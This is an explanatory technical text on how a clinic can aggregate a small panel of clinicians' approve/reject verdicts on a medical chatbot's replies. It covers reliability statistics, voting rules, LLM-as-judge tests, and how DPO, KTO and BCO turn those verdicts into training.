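In the earlier example, the variances were 4 between replies, 2 from reviewer severity and 2 from error. With three reviewers and 100 replies, the standard error of the mean score is 0.84 points. A bootstrap over replies alone would put it at about 0.22, because it would miss the variation in severity between reviewers. Rating 1,000 replies instead of 100 would only reduce the standard error to 0.82, while doubling the panel to six would reduce it to 0.61.

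Comparing two versions of the model is much easier, as long as the same reviewers judge both. A strict reviewer marks both versions down, so her strictness cancels out of the difference, but any preference she has for one version's style remains. A clinic that changes its panel between rounds loses most of this advantage.

If reviewers judge some replies twice, the theory can also separate error due to lasting differences of opinion about particular replies from error due to a reviewer's mood on the day. Suppose the differences of opinion account for 1.5 of the error variance of 2, and mood for 0.5. Having one reviewer rate every reply twice would then raise reliability from 0.50 to only 0.53, whereas adding a second reviewer instead would raise it to 0.67.

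A small panel can show that its own members differ, but it gives a very poor estimate of how much clinicians in general differ. If the estimated variance in severity from three reviewers' average ratings is 2, and severity follows a bell curve across the profession, the 95% interval starts at about 0.5 and its upper end exceeds the largest variance possible on a ten-point scale. With ten reviewers and the same estimate, the interval would be about 0.9 to 6.7.

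### What averaging adds

A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 predicts how reliability rises as a panel grows. If one reviewer's ratings have reliability *R*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability:

*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* had a pooled single-reviewer ICC of 0.269. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of their three ratings a reliability of (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or about 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take eleven reviewers.

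| Reviewers averaged | Starting from 0.269 | Starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers are interchangeable and that their errors are independent, so one reviewer's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate. If reviewers share a bias, such as a liking for confident replies, the ICC counts its effect as a real difference in quality. A reliability of 0.80 therefore means only that a second panel of eleven from the same profession would give similar averages.

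Shared errors also limit how much extra reviewers can add. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*, averaging the judgments of *k* reviewers reduces the error only as much as averaging those of *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers would. With a correlation of 0.3, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 2.7, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 3.3.

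### More outputs or more reviewers

A clinic that has the capacity for 300 verdicts could have three people judge each of 100 replies or one person judge each of 300. Published recommendations on this choice conflict, mostly because the studies were designed to measure different things.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated the choice using response patterns from five datasets, including social media comments labelled for toxicity and chatbot conversations labelled for safety. One simulated model answered exactly as the human population did, and another answered with some random noise added. They looked for the smallest number of verdicts that could reliably show that the first model was better.

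When Pandita and colleagues scored each model on how often its most common answer matched the reviewers' most common answer, one or two verdicts per item worked best in four of the five datasets, and the total needed was between 250 and 2,500 verdicts. When they scored how closely each model matched the full spread of human answers, a total of 250 to 1,000 verdicts was enough, but each item needed 40 to 240. They conclude that having more reviewers per item is often the better use of resources. That is good advice for studying how people divide over an output, but it is less relevant to a clinic that has only three clinicians and wants a yes or no on each reply. All the results come from simulations, in which the simulated models answered each item as many times as the reviewers did.

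Other studies also disagree about whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison more reproducible than fewer responses on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, when ranking systems, one rating on each document gave more stable results than two ratings on half as many documents. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), work by Dorner and Hardt also supports rating more items when the budget is large, under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons.

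These simulations generally treated verdicts on different items as unrelated, although in practice the same people judge many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed that assumption by resampling whole reviewers. Using a dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, they compared two simulated models with 5,000 verdicts. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a difference, rose from 0.019 to 0.045 once they kept track of who gave each verdict. In the toxicity data, where a separate group judged each batch of 20 comments, the number of verdicts needed to compare models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. A clinic that gives Monday's replies to one group and Tuesday's to another has the same problem, because it can't easily tell whether a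 batch was worse or its reviewers were stricter.

A mixed design makes sense for A, B and C. All three could judge the same 50 replies, and each could judge another 50 alone. This would use the same 300 verdicts but cover 200 replies instead of 100, and the clinic could still measure agreement. The drawback is that 150 replies would have no second opinion, which matters more if the developers train on each verdict than if they only want an average.

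### Rules for combining verdicts

When several clinicians judge the same reply, the clinic needs a rule for combining their verdicts, such as a majority vote. Suppose each of three reviewers is right 80% of the time, on both acceptable and unacceptable replies, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

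If the clinic demands unanimous approval, only 0.8% of unacceptable replies get through (0.2³), but so do only 51.2% of acceptable ones. In a batch with 90 acceptable and 10 unacceptable replies, the rules would give these results on average:

| Rule for approving a reply | Acceptable replies approved (of 90) | Unacceptable replies approved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 72.0 | 2.0 |
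| At least two of three approve | 80.6 | 1.0 |
| All three approve | 46.1 | 0.1 |
| At least one approves | 89.3 | 4.9 |

Requiring unanimous approval is attractive if the approved replies go straight to patients, but it is a bad way to collect examples of what the model should avoid, because about 44 of the 54 replies it rejects are acceptable. For training, the developers could instead treat only unanimous approvals as good examples and only unanimous rejections as bad ones. About 5.1 of the 5.8 unanimous rejections would be correct, but this would leave out nearly half the batch.

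Requiring unanimity gives every reviewer a veto over everything, including tone. A narrower veto may work better. A clinic, for example, could let any reviewer block a reply by naming a specific danger to the patient, and settle everything else by majority vote. It could also give one person a veto over one subject, such as a pharmacist over drug interactions.

On these assumptions, having a fourth clinician of the same ability adjudicate split cases would be no more accurate than majority voting. When the panel splits two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time, as often as the fourth clinician would be if she decided alone. An adjudicator helps if she knows more than the panel or has more information, such as the patient's medication list. If she were right on 95% of the split cases, overall accuracy would rise from 89.6% to 96.8%. Discussion can also help when one reviewer has noticed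 something the others missed. The clinic should still keep the original verdicts, since verdicts given after a discussion are no longer independent.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These figures hold only if reviewers make mistakes independently. Their mistakes can coincide even when they don't confer, because some replies are harder to judge than others. Suppose each reviewer is right 95% of the time on two thirds of the replies and 50% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 82.9% of the time.

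| How mistakes coincide | Majority right | Unacceptable replies approved by all three | Acceptable replies approved by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 89.6% | 0.8% | 51.2% |
| A third of replies are hard for everyone | 82.9% | 4.2% | 61.3% |
| All three always give the same verdict on half the replies | 84.8% | 10.4% | 65.6% |
| All three always give the same verdict | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

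Shared mistakes weaken the unanimity rule most. If the reviewers effectively share one judgement on half the replies, the rule lets through thirteen times as many unacceptable replies as it would if their mistakes were independent. This is a problem because panels usually require unanimity for safety.

In practice, some items do seem harder to judge than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared how three doctoral students, 13 language models and 165 crowd workers applied the same instructions to classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The texts that divided the students also divided the models and the crowd workers. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the texts and instructions, and found that clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement. Because the study measures disagreement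 rather than error, it can't show how often all the annotators are wrong about the same text. But it is evidence against assuming that every reply is equally hard to judge.

The clinic can't work out how often its reviewers are right from the agreement rate either. Two reviewers who agree on 91% of replies might each be right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes, or each be right only 80% of the time and make mostly the same mistakes. To tell these cases apart, the clinic needs some replies whose correct verdict it knows from another source, such as a full chart review.

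### Weighting reviewers by their accuracy

Majority voting gives a careful reviewer and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each reviewer's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. For a panel that approves or rejects, it works as follows:

1. Start with a rough probability that each reply is acceptable, such as the share of reviewers who approved it.
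2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and estimate how common acceptable replies are and how often each reviewer approves acceptable and unacceptable ones.
3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each reply is acceptable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the procedure estimates that 90% of replies are acceptable, that A and B each approve 90% of acceptable replies and 60% of unacceptable ones, and that C approves 98% of acceptable replies and 5% of unacceptable ones. A and B approve a reply, but C rejects it. Under these estimates, the probability that a reply is acceptable and gets these verdicts is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.0146. The probability that it is unacceptable and gets them is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.0342. The reply therefore has only a 30% chance of being acceptable, even though two of the three reviewers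 approved it.

The method can also be applied to the panel's batch of 100 replies, in which 80 received three approvals, 8 two, 6 one and 6 none. If all three clinicians are equally accurate, the best fit is that 86% of the replies are acceptable, and that each clinician approves about 98% of acceptable replies and 25% of unacceptable ones. A reply with two approvals then has a 76% chance of being acceptable, and a reply with one approval only a 3% chance. The clinic can therefore safely reject replies with only one approval, but it is worth reviewing those with two again.

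These estimates are fragile. The 25% is based on about 14 unacceptable replies, none of which the clinic can identify for certain. The model also assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are independent among replies that are truly acceptable, and likewise among those that are not. If A and B tend to miss the same problem, their agreement makes them look accurate and makes C, who sees it, look unreliable. A panel of three can't test this assumption. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of approval and rejection, which give seven independent frequencies. The full model has seven unknowns, so estimating them uses all seven frequencies and leaves none to check the fit. Two reviewers don't provide enough information even to estimate the unknowns.

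Larger panels give the Dawid–Skene method more data. *STABLEVAL* (2026) tested it on a public set of 960 chatbot responses, with 65 reviewers and about seven verdicts per response. Reviewers were unanimous on only 16.6% of the responses. When the researchers dropped some reviewers at random, the ranking of the chatbots changed less with Dawid–Skene than with majority voting, and least with the paper's own method. Stability counts in a method's favour only if the ranking is also correct, which this comparison can't establish.

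### Keeping the disagreement

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every reply has one correct verdict. When clinicians reasonably differ, the clinic may prefer to preserve their disagreement. The simplest way is to use a soft label, which records the share of reviewers who approved instead of a single verdict. A majority label hides how divided the reviewers were. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives the example of two comments that both count as toxic, although reviewers were nearly evenly divided on one and leaned heavily towards "toxic" on the other.

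With three reviewers, though, a soft label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If clinicians overall were evenly divided over a reply, a panel of three would still be unanimous a quarter of the time. A soft label from A, B and C is therefore a reasonable warning that a reply is contentious, but a poor estimate of how the profession would divide.

Another option is to train a model to predict each reviewer's verdict separately. The clinic could then see that A would probably approve a reply and C would not, and decide whose standard should apply. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) describes two ways to score such models. One calculates accuracy for each reviewer and averages the results, so reviewers who gave the most verdicts don't dominate the score. The other checks whether the model predicts disagreement on the outputs where people disagreed. Separate predictions suit a panel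 whose members have distinct and consistent philosophies, as the three psychiatrists seem to. But the model needs enough verdicts from each person to learn from, and 100 replies with a dozen rejections is very little data.

### Whether a model can stand in for a reviewer

Because clinicians' time is the main constraint, a clinic may want a language model to take one place on the panel. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether to allow this. The test needs at least three human reviewers and usually 50 to 100 outputs that they have all judged.

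The test leaves out one reviewer at a time. To compare the model with A, the clinic checks for each reply whether the model's verdict or A's matches those of B and C better. It then calculates the share of replies on which the model did at least as well as A, and the share on which A did at least as well as the model, with ties counting towards both. The model beats A if a t-test shows that its share is significantly higher than A's share minus epsilon, an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The clinic repeats the comparison for B and C and corrects for multiple tests. It may use the model if the model beats at least half of the reviewers, which means two on a panel of three.

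The allowance can change the result. Suppose the model matches B and C better than A does on 6 replies, A matches them better on 10, and the other 84 are ties. A is ahead by only 0.04, so the model wins comfortably with an epsilon of 0.2 (t = −4.0) but would lose with no allowance.

The basic test is also a poor fit for a clinic whose replies are mostly acceptable, because a fake judge that approves everything without reading it can pass. In the panel's batch of 100, 8 replies had two approvals and 6 were rejected by everyone. If A was the only clinician to reject 3 of those 8, the fake judge does better than A on those 3, worse on the 6 and equally well on the other 91. A leads by only 0.03, which is small enough that the fake judge still beats A under the test's rules. If B was the lone rejecter on another 3 and C on the last 2, the fake judge beats them as well, even with the stricter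 epsilon of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified version for lopsided labels, which the clinic would certainly need.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the test, handles this case better. It replaces one randomly chosen human verdict on each output with the model's verdict and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, it allows disagreement (1 − alpha) to rise by about a tenth. The clinic's panel has a disagreement of 0.42, so the limit would be about 0.46. Substituting the fake judge would raise disagreement to 0.74, so the judge would clearly fail. The test still needs about 100 outputs with three human verdicts on each, but different people can review different outputs. Omar and colleagues report that it makes more correct decisions in simulations than the original, though the two teams overlap and the evidence so far is their own.

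Real models pass fairly often, depending on the task. The newer study tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and they passed in 35% of the combinations with standard prompting and 47% with each model's best prompt. A model can also pass on a task overall but fail on parts of it. In the earlier study, experts assessed emotional support that language models had written for queer young people. GPT-4o passed overall, but when the researchers tested ten qualities separately, all six models failed on four of them, often those that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A clinic should therefore test medical safety separately from tone.

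Both tests measure a model against the panel, so they are only as good as the panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always matched the majority verdict would get a perfect score on their measure, even if the majority was wrong. They also warn that a model may pass only because the human reviewers are weak, and ask researchers to report how well the humans agreed. Omar and colleagues recommend an agreement of at least 0.2 before running their test. The two annotators in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* fell short of that, and the paper concludes that it had no human standard for validating any judge. In the same study, the models agreed with one another far more than with either human. A clinic that replaced all three clinicians with models could therefore see agreement rise sharply while losing much of the independence that makes three opinions more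 useful than one.

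## How approvals and rejections train a model

Whatever rule the clinic uses to combine its verdicts, the developers still have to turn them into a change in the model. Most methods adjust the weights so that some replies become more probable and others less. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time and gives every possible next one a probability, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of these. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model, and track how far each reply's probability has moved:

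implied reward = log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model)

Every reply starts with an implied reward of 0 because the two models are identical at first. The implied reward is 0.69 for a reply that has become twice as probable and −0.69 for one that has become half as probable. Most of the formulas below also use the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12.

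### Fine-tuning on approved replies

The simplest method discards the rejected replies and fine-tunes on the rest. For each approved reply, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

loss = −log(probability of the approved reply)

Training a model only on approved replies makes those replies more probable but has no direct effect on rejected ones. A rejected reply that is excellent apart from one dangerous sentence resembles the approved replies, so its probability may well rise too.

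Filtering also changes the model little when the panel approves most drafts. The model wrote those drafts itself, so training on all of them would leave it roughly unchanged. Removing 10 out of 100 makes only a small difference, and the remaining 90 contain little information about what was wrong with the rejected 10. Filtering is more useful when the model often fails, or when the approved replies include versions that clinicians have corrected.

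### A reward model and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts by training a second model, the reward model, to predict the reviewers' verdicts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard version, which learns from preference pairs:

reward-model loss = −log σ(reward of the preferred reply − reward of the other reply)

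The reward model assigns each reply a single number, its reward. If one reply's reward is 2 points higher than another's, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers it is σ(2), or 88%, where σ is the logistic function. A clinic that has only approvals and rejections can train the reward model to predict approval instead of preference, with a loss of −log σ(reward) for each approved reply and −log σ(−reward) for each rejected one.

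The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to increase:

average reward − β × average implied reward of the model's own replies

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model's replies close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

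The panel's verdicts affect the language model only through the reward model. A few hundred verdicts can therefore guide training on many thousands of new replies, but any mistake the reward model has learned from them can also affect that training. If the reward model has only ten rejections to learn from, and most of the rejected replies happened to be long, it might simply learn to mark down long replies.

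### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result about the objective above. For any reward, the best possible model gives each reply this probability:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / a constant for that message

Rearranging this gives the reward as β times the implied reward, plus a term that depends only on the patient's message. Two replies to the same message share that term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

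DPO loss = −log σ(β × implied reward of the preferred reply − β × implied reward of the other reply)

At the start, both implied rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the gap between the replies widens in the right direction. The strength of each update depends on how wrong the model is about the pair. A scaled gap of 2 in the wrong direction gives an update 88% of its maximum strength, while the same gap in the right direction gives it 12%. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. A drawback is that a mislabeled pair keeps producing strong updates for as long as the model's implied rewards strongly contradict the label.

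In the original experiments, DPO did as well as or better than reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. The largest models had 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so the preferred reply can become less probable as long as the other reply's probability falls further. If the preferred reply's probability halves and the other's drops to a tenth of its starting value, the loss still falls, from 0.69 to 0.62 with β at 0.1. Some developers prevent this by adding the fine-tuning loss for the preferred reply, as in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a study that used people's mouse movements to help predict their preferences.

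A preference pair also doesn't record whether the preferred reply was good. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10. If it trains on pairs in which a reply scoring 8 is preferred to one scoring 6, making the 8 more probable could make the model worse. The paper proposes two alternatives to DPO. APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, which suits pairs whose preferred reply is better than the model's usual output. APO-down lowers the probability of both replies, but lowers the other more, which suits pairs whose preferred reply is worse than the model's usual output.

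The main obstacle for the clinic is that DPO needs two replies to the same message. The panel judged one draft per message, so its 300 verdicts contain no pairs.

### Kahneman–Tversky optimization

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) can train on approvals and rejections of single replies. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly. In KTO, the gain or loss is the reply's implied reward minus a reference point:

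loss for an approved reply = approval weight × [1 − σ(β × (implied reward − reference point))]

loss for a rejected reply = rejection weight × [1 − σ(β × (reference point − implied reward))]

Training pushes the implied rewards of approved replies above the reference point and those of rejected replies below it. The reference point is the KL divergence, which is the average implied reward of the model's own replies. Calculating it exactly would require generating many new replies, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from each small training batch. They match every message with the reply to a different message, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. The reference point discourages training from raising an approved reply's implied reward by making similar text more probable everywhere, because the reference point then rises as well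 and the loss hardly improves. Removing the reference point lowered scores on two reasoning benchmarks by 3.6 and 4.0 points.

The two weights matter when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose the panel gives 90 approvals and 10 rejections. With equal weights, the approvals have nine times as much total influence as the rejections. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that:

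(approval weight × number of approvals) / (rejection weight × number of rejections) is between 1 and 1.5

If the approval weight is 1, the rejection weight should be between 6 and 9. The researchers add that where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic language, the rejections could have more total influence than the approvals, which in this batch means a rejection weight above 9.

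Heavy weights also increase the effect of mistaken rejections. When few replies are unacceptable, even reviewers who are right 95% of the time can be wrong in half of their rejections, and KTO would give each mistake as much influence as six to nine approvals. Before using such weights, the clinic should have someone recheck the rejections, which is quick when there are only ten.

The evidence for the rule comes mostly from the opposite imbalance, where rejections outnumber approvals. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the approved examples, gave the remaining ones a weight of about 13, and still outperformed DPO. On balanced data, halving the approval weight cut the score on one reasoning benchmark from 52.6 to 30.5 but slightly raised the score on a coding benchmark. A year later, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapted KTO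 to models that don't write strictly from left to right, and still listed a principled choice of weights as future work.

KTO also handles surprising verdicts differently from DPO. Its updates are strongest for replies near the reference point and weaken for those far above or below it. If a reviewer approves a reply that the rest of the data has made very improbable, the approval has little effect on the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful when the label is wrong, but acknowledge that the model may also fail to learn from examples that are hard but correctly labeled. This is a concern for a clinic because, when most advice to take ibuprofen is fine, the one rejection that concerns a patient on warfarin looks much like an error.

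In the 2024 experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Most of those tests split preference pairs into separate approvals and rejections, but one kept only a single output per prompt, which is the kind of data a clinic would have. In that test, KTO's outputs beat the comparison answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, so this is stronger evidence that KTO works without pairs than that it outperforms DPO.

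### Binary classifier optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, took a more direct approach, known as BCO. They treat the language model as a classifier that predicts approval from β times the implied reward. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which is large when a classifier is confident and wrong:

loss for an approved reply = −log σ(β × implied reward)

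loss for a rejected reply = −log σ(−β × implied reward)

Jung and colleagues proved that, for an approved and a rejected reply to the same message, these two losses always add up to more than the DPO loss. Let *a* be the scaled reward of the approved reply and *b* the scaled reward of the rejected one with its sign reversed. The DPO loss is log(1 + exp(−*a* − *b*)). The sum of the two cross-entropy losses is the logarithm of:

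(1 + exp(−*a*)) × (1 + exp(−*b*)) = 1 + exp(−*a* − *b*) + exp(−*a*) + exp(−*b*)

The last two terms are always positive, so the cross-entropy is always larger than the DPO loss. Training that makes the cross-entropy small therefore makes the DPO loss small too, even though no reviewer compared two replies.

The cross-entropy bound on the DPO loss can be loose. If the approved reply has a scaled reward of 5 and the rejected one 3, the DPO loss is 0.13 because the approved reply has the higher reward, but the cross-entropy is 3.06 because the rejected reply's reward is above zero. To tighten the bound, BCO subtracts from both rewards a threshold halfway between the average reward for approved replies and the average for rejected ones. With a threshold of 4, the cross-entropy falls to 0.63.

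The proof also assumes that the approved and rejected replies answer the same messages, which is usually not true in a clinic. Suppose that 60 of the 90 approvals but only 2 of the 10 rejections concern prescription renewals, while 5 approvals and 5 rejections concern drug interactions. Training would then mostly push the model towards its replies about renewals and away from its replies about interactions, with few examples of good answers about interactions, the harder subject.

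BCO compensates by giving each rejection a weight, which is the share of approvals that answer the same kind of message divided by the share of rejections that do. A rejected renewal reply gets a weight of (60/90) / (2/10), or 3.3, and a rejected interaction reply gets (5/90) / (5/10), or 0.11. In practice, a small classifier estimates the ratio from the text of the message. The derivation assumes equal numbers of approvals and rejections, so a clinic with nine times as many approvals would have to divide the classifier's odds by nine.

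These weights make the two sets comparable, but they also leave the rejections with almost no influence on the subject where the model fails most. Jung and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can still be better than leaving the rejections at full weight. They took the approvals mainly from one kind of task and the rejections mainly from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both verdicts, KTO and the unweighted version of BCO made the model worse on the task that supplied the rejections, while BCO improved it. In a simulation of user feedback, a small model's win rate against GPT-3.5 was 12.2% with plain cross-entropy and 16.2% with the full method. GPT-4 judged all the comparisons, and the approvals were high helpfulness scores in an existing dataset, so the results don't show how BCO performs with a panel of experts. The clinic could address the problem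 more directly by having clinicians write some good replies about drug interactions or correct bad ones.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that BCO's threshold drifts towards whichever verdict dominates a training batch. If the panel approves 90% of replies, 43% of random batches of eight contain no rejections. To correct this, Ma and colleagues keep a separate running average for each verdict and set the threshold midway between the two. In their tests this helped most when data were scarce or unbalanced, as they are for most small panels.

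### Revising the prompt or rubric

Developers can also change the prompt instead of the weights. Someone reads the rejected replies, looks for a common fault and adds a sentence to the prompt, such as "Never tell a patient to stop a prescribed medicine." This method doesn't minimise a loss, and the rejected replies become less probable only to the extent that the model follows the instruction. But developers often need only ten rejections to think of a sentence, anyone can read it, and the clinic can remove it if it does harm. Revising the rubric affects the model only if the prompt includes the rubric or developers use it to choose or score training examples.

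Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches on a different problem, imitating how a particular person writes. They scored a 7-billion-parameter model by how many words its text shared with what the person had actually written. On news headlines, the unchanged model scored 0.119. Adding samples of the person's writing to the prompt raised this to 0.141, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.203. On reviews, samples in the prompt lowered the score from 0.287 to 0.272, while fine-tuning raised it to 0.319. Much of the gain on headlines came from learning to write headlines in general, since a model fine-tuned only on other people's headlines scored 0.200. Larger models follow instructions better, so the gap may be smaller for the models a clinic would use today.

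### Two approvals and one rejection

Suppose a patient who takes blood-pressure tablets asks what she can use for a blocked nose, and the draft suggests a decongestant for a few days. Reviewers A and B approve the draft, but C rejects it because decongestants can raise blood pressure.

If two of three clinicians approve a draft and one rejects it, the developers could pass the vote on as a majority label (one approval), as three separate labels, or as a weighted label. The weighted label would be one approval with a third of the usual weight, because approvals lead by one vote out of three. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of drafts, so this example also assumes a second draft that all three clinicians approve.

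| Method | Majority label | Three separate labels | Weighted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | One approved example | Two approved examples, where a unanimous reply would supply three | One example at a third of the weight |
| Reward model that predicts approval | Prediction pushed towards 100% | Prediction pushed towards 67% | Pushed towards 100%, with a third of the force |
| DPO, with the second draft | A tie, so no pair | One pair, from C, in favour of the second draft | The same pair at a third of the weight |
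| KTO, equal weights | Reply becomes more probable | More probable, with a third of the force of three approvals | More probable, with a third of the usual force |
| KTO, rejections weighted 6 to 9 | More probable | Less probable | More probable, with a third of the usual force |
| BCO | Pushed further and further above the threshold | Settles near the threshold, on a side that depends on the balance of verdicts | Pushed above the threshold, with a third of the force |
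| Prompt revision | Nothing to look into | C's rejection is there to follow up | The low weight is a reason to look again |

KTO with separate labels gives the most surprising result. Two approvals push the reply up with a force of 2, but C's rejection pushes it down with a force of 6 to 9. The net push of −4 to −7 is stronger than the +3 that three approvals would give. Weights meant to correct an imbalance across the whole batch have let C's rejection override the two approvals of this reply. BCO has a similar problem because its formula averages approvals and rejections separately. In a batch with 90% approvals, each rejection counts nine times as much as an approval, even before any weighting by subject, so two approvals and one rejection would leave the reply below the threshold.

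C is right about the decongestant, so the veto helps here, but it would have the same effect if C had only disliked the greeting. The majority label omits C's objection, and the weighted label records the size of the split but not who disagreed or why. A clinic that wants to let reviewers veto dangerous outputs should therefore build that veto into the labels, because otherwise the training weights may create one by accident.

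When reviewers vote directly between two drafts, DPO can leave the minority's choice more probable than the majority's. If the vote is two to one and each vote is a separate label, the best fit makes the majority's choice 2^(1/β) times more probable relative to the other draft than it was before, or 1,024 times with β at 0.1. The probabilities of whole replies can differ by far more than that. If the minority's choice was 10,000 times more probable under the reference model, it remains more probable after training. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that this can happen, and that KTO with equal weights always moves the model towards the majority's choice.

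Weighting labels also requires a measure of confidence, which most reviewers never give. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* used a version of DPO that emphasises confident choices, but only for labels predicted by a reward model. It used ordinary DPO for people's own choices, because these came without a confidence score. With a panel of three, whether the vote on a reply is unanimous or split can serve as a rough substitute.

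Another option is to use different training methods depending on whether reviewers agree. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *MentalHospital* to train models that grade simulated psychiatric consultations. Five language models scored each sample from 1 to 5 and explained their scores. When enough of them agreed, the explanations became examples for fine-tuning. When they didn't, a clinician chose the best explanation, and the researchers built DPO pairs by preferring every explanation with the same score to every explanation with a different one. If two explanations shared the chosen score and three did not, one decision could produce six pairs, and a mistake by the clinician would make all six wrong. After both stages, the graders' average weighted kappa with experts was 0.944, against 0.677 for a general-purpose model.

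### What a rejection leaves out

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much developers can learn from a verdict. When a panel approves 90% of replies, an approval carries only 0.15 bits of information, because it was likely anyway, and a rejection carries 3.3 bits. The average is 0.47 bits per verdict, so 100 verdicts from one reviewer carry about 47 bits, less than a computer uses to store a six-letter word. If a reply has eight sentences and any of them could be at fault, identifying the right one takes another 3 bits. Grading the fault on a four-point scale of seriousness takes up to 2 more. C's rejection of the decongestant reply doesn't show which sentence was at fault or how serious the fault was.

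If a rejection doesn't specify which part of a reply was wrong, training makes "I'm sorry you're feeling blocked up" less probable along with the advice about the decongestant. This evens out over thousands of verdicts because approved replies contain similar sentences, but ten rejections are too few for that.

Ma and colleagues found evidence that penalizing the good material in rejected texts harms training. They trained models to imitate one person's writing, treating that person's texts as approved and other people's as rejected. Most of the "rejected" texts were good, and both KTO and BCO did worse than fine-tuning on the person's own texts. On reviews, KTO scored 0.298 and BCO 0.315, against 0.319 for fine-tuning. The researchers then estimated how much the approved and rejected texts had in common and reduced the penalty by a matching share, which raised the score to 0.353. Other people's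 writing is a much noisier source of rejections than a clinician's verdict, but rejecting a whole reply for one bad sentence also penalizes good material, on a smaller scale.

A rejection also doesn't include a better answer. Training lowers the probability of the rejected reply, which raises the total probability of other replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect this increase to be scattered if the model has already been fine-tuned on the approved replies. If the rejected reply recommended an unsuitable medicine, a reply that recommends a different unsuitable medicine could become more likely.

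An edit locates the fault and supplies a replacement. If a reviewer changes "a decongestant" to "a saline spray", the original and edited replies form a preference pair that differs by only a few words. The words before the change have the same probabilities in both replies, so those probabilities cancel in the DPO loss, and training concentrates on the change and what follows it.

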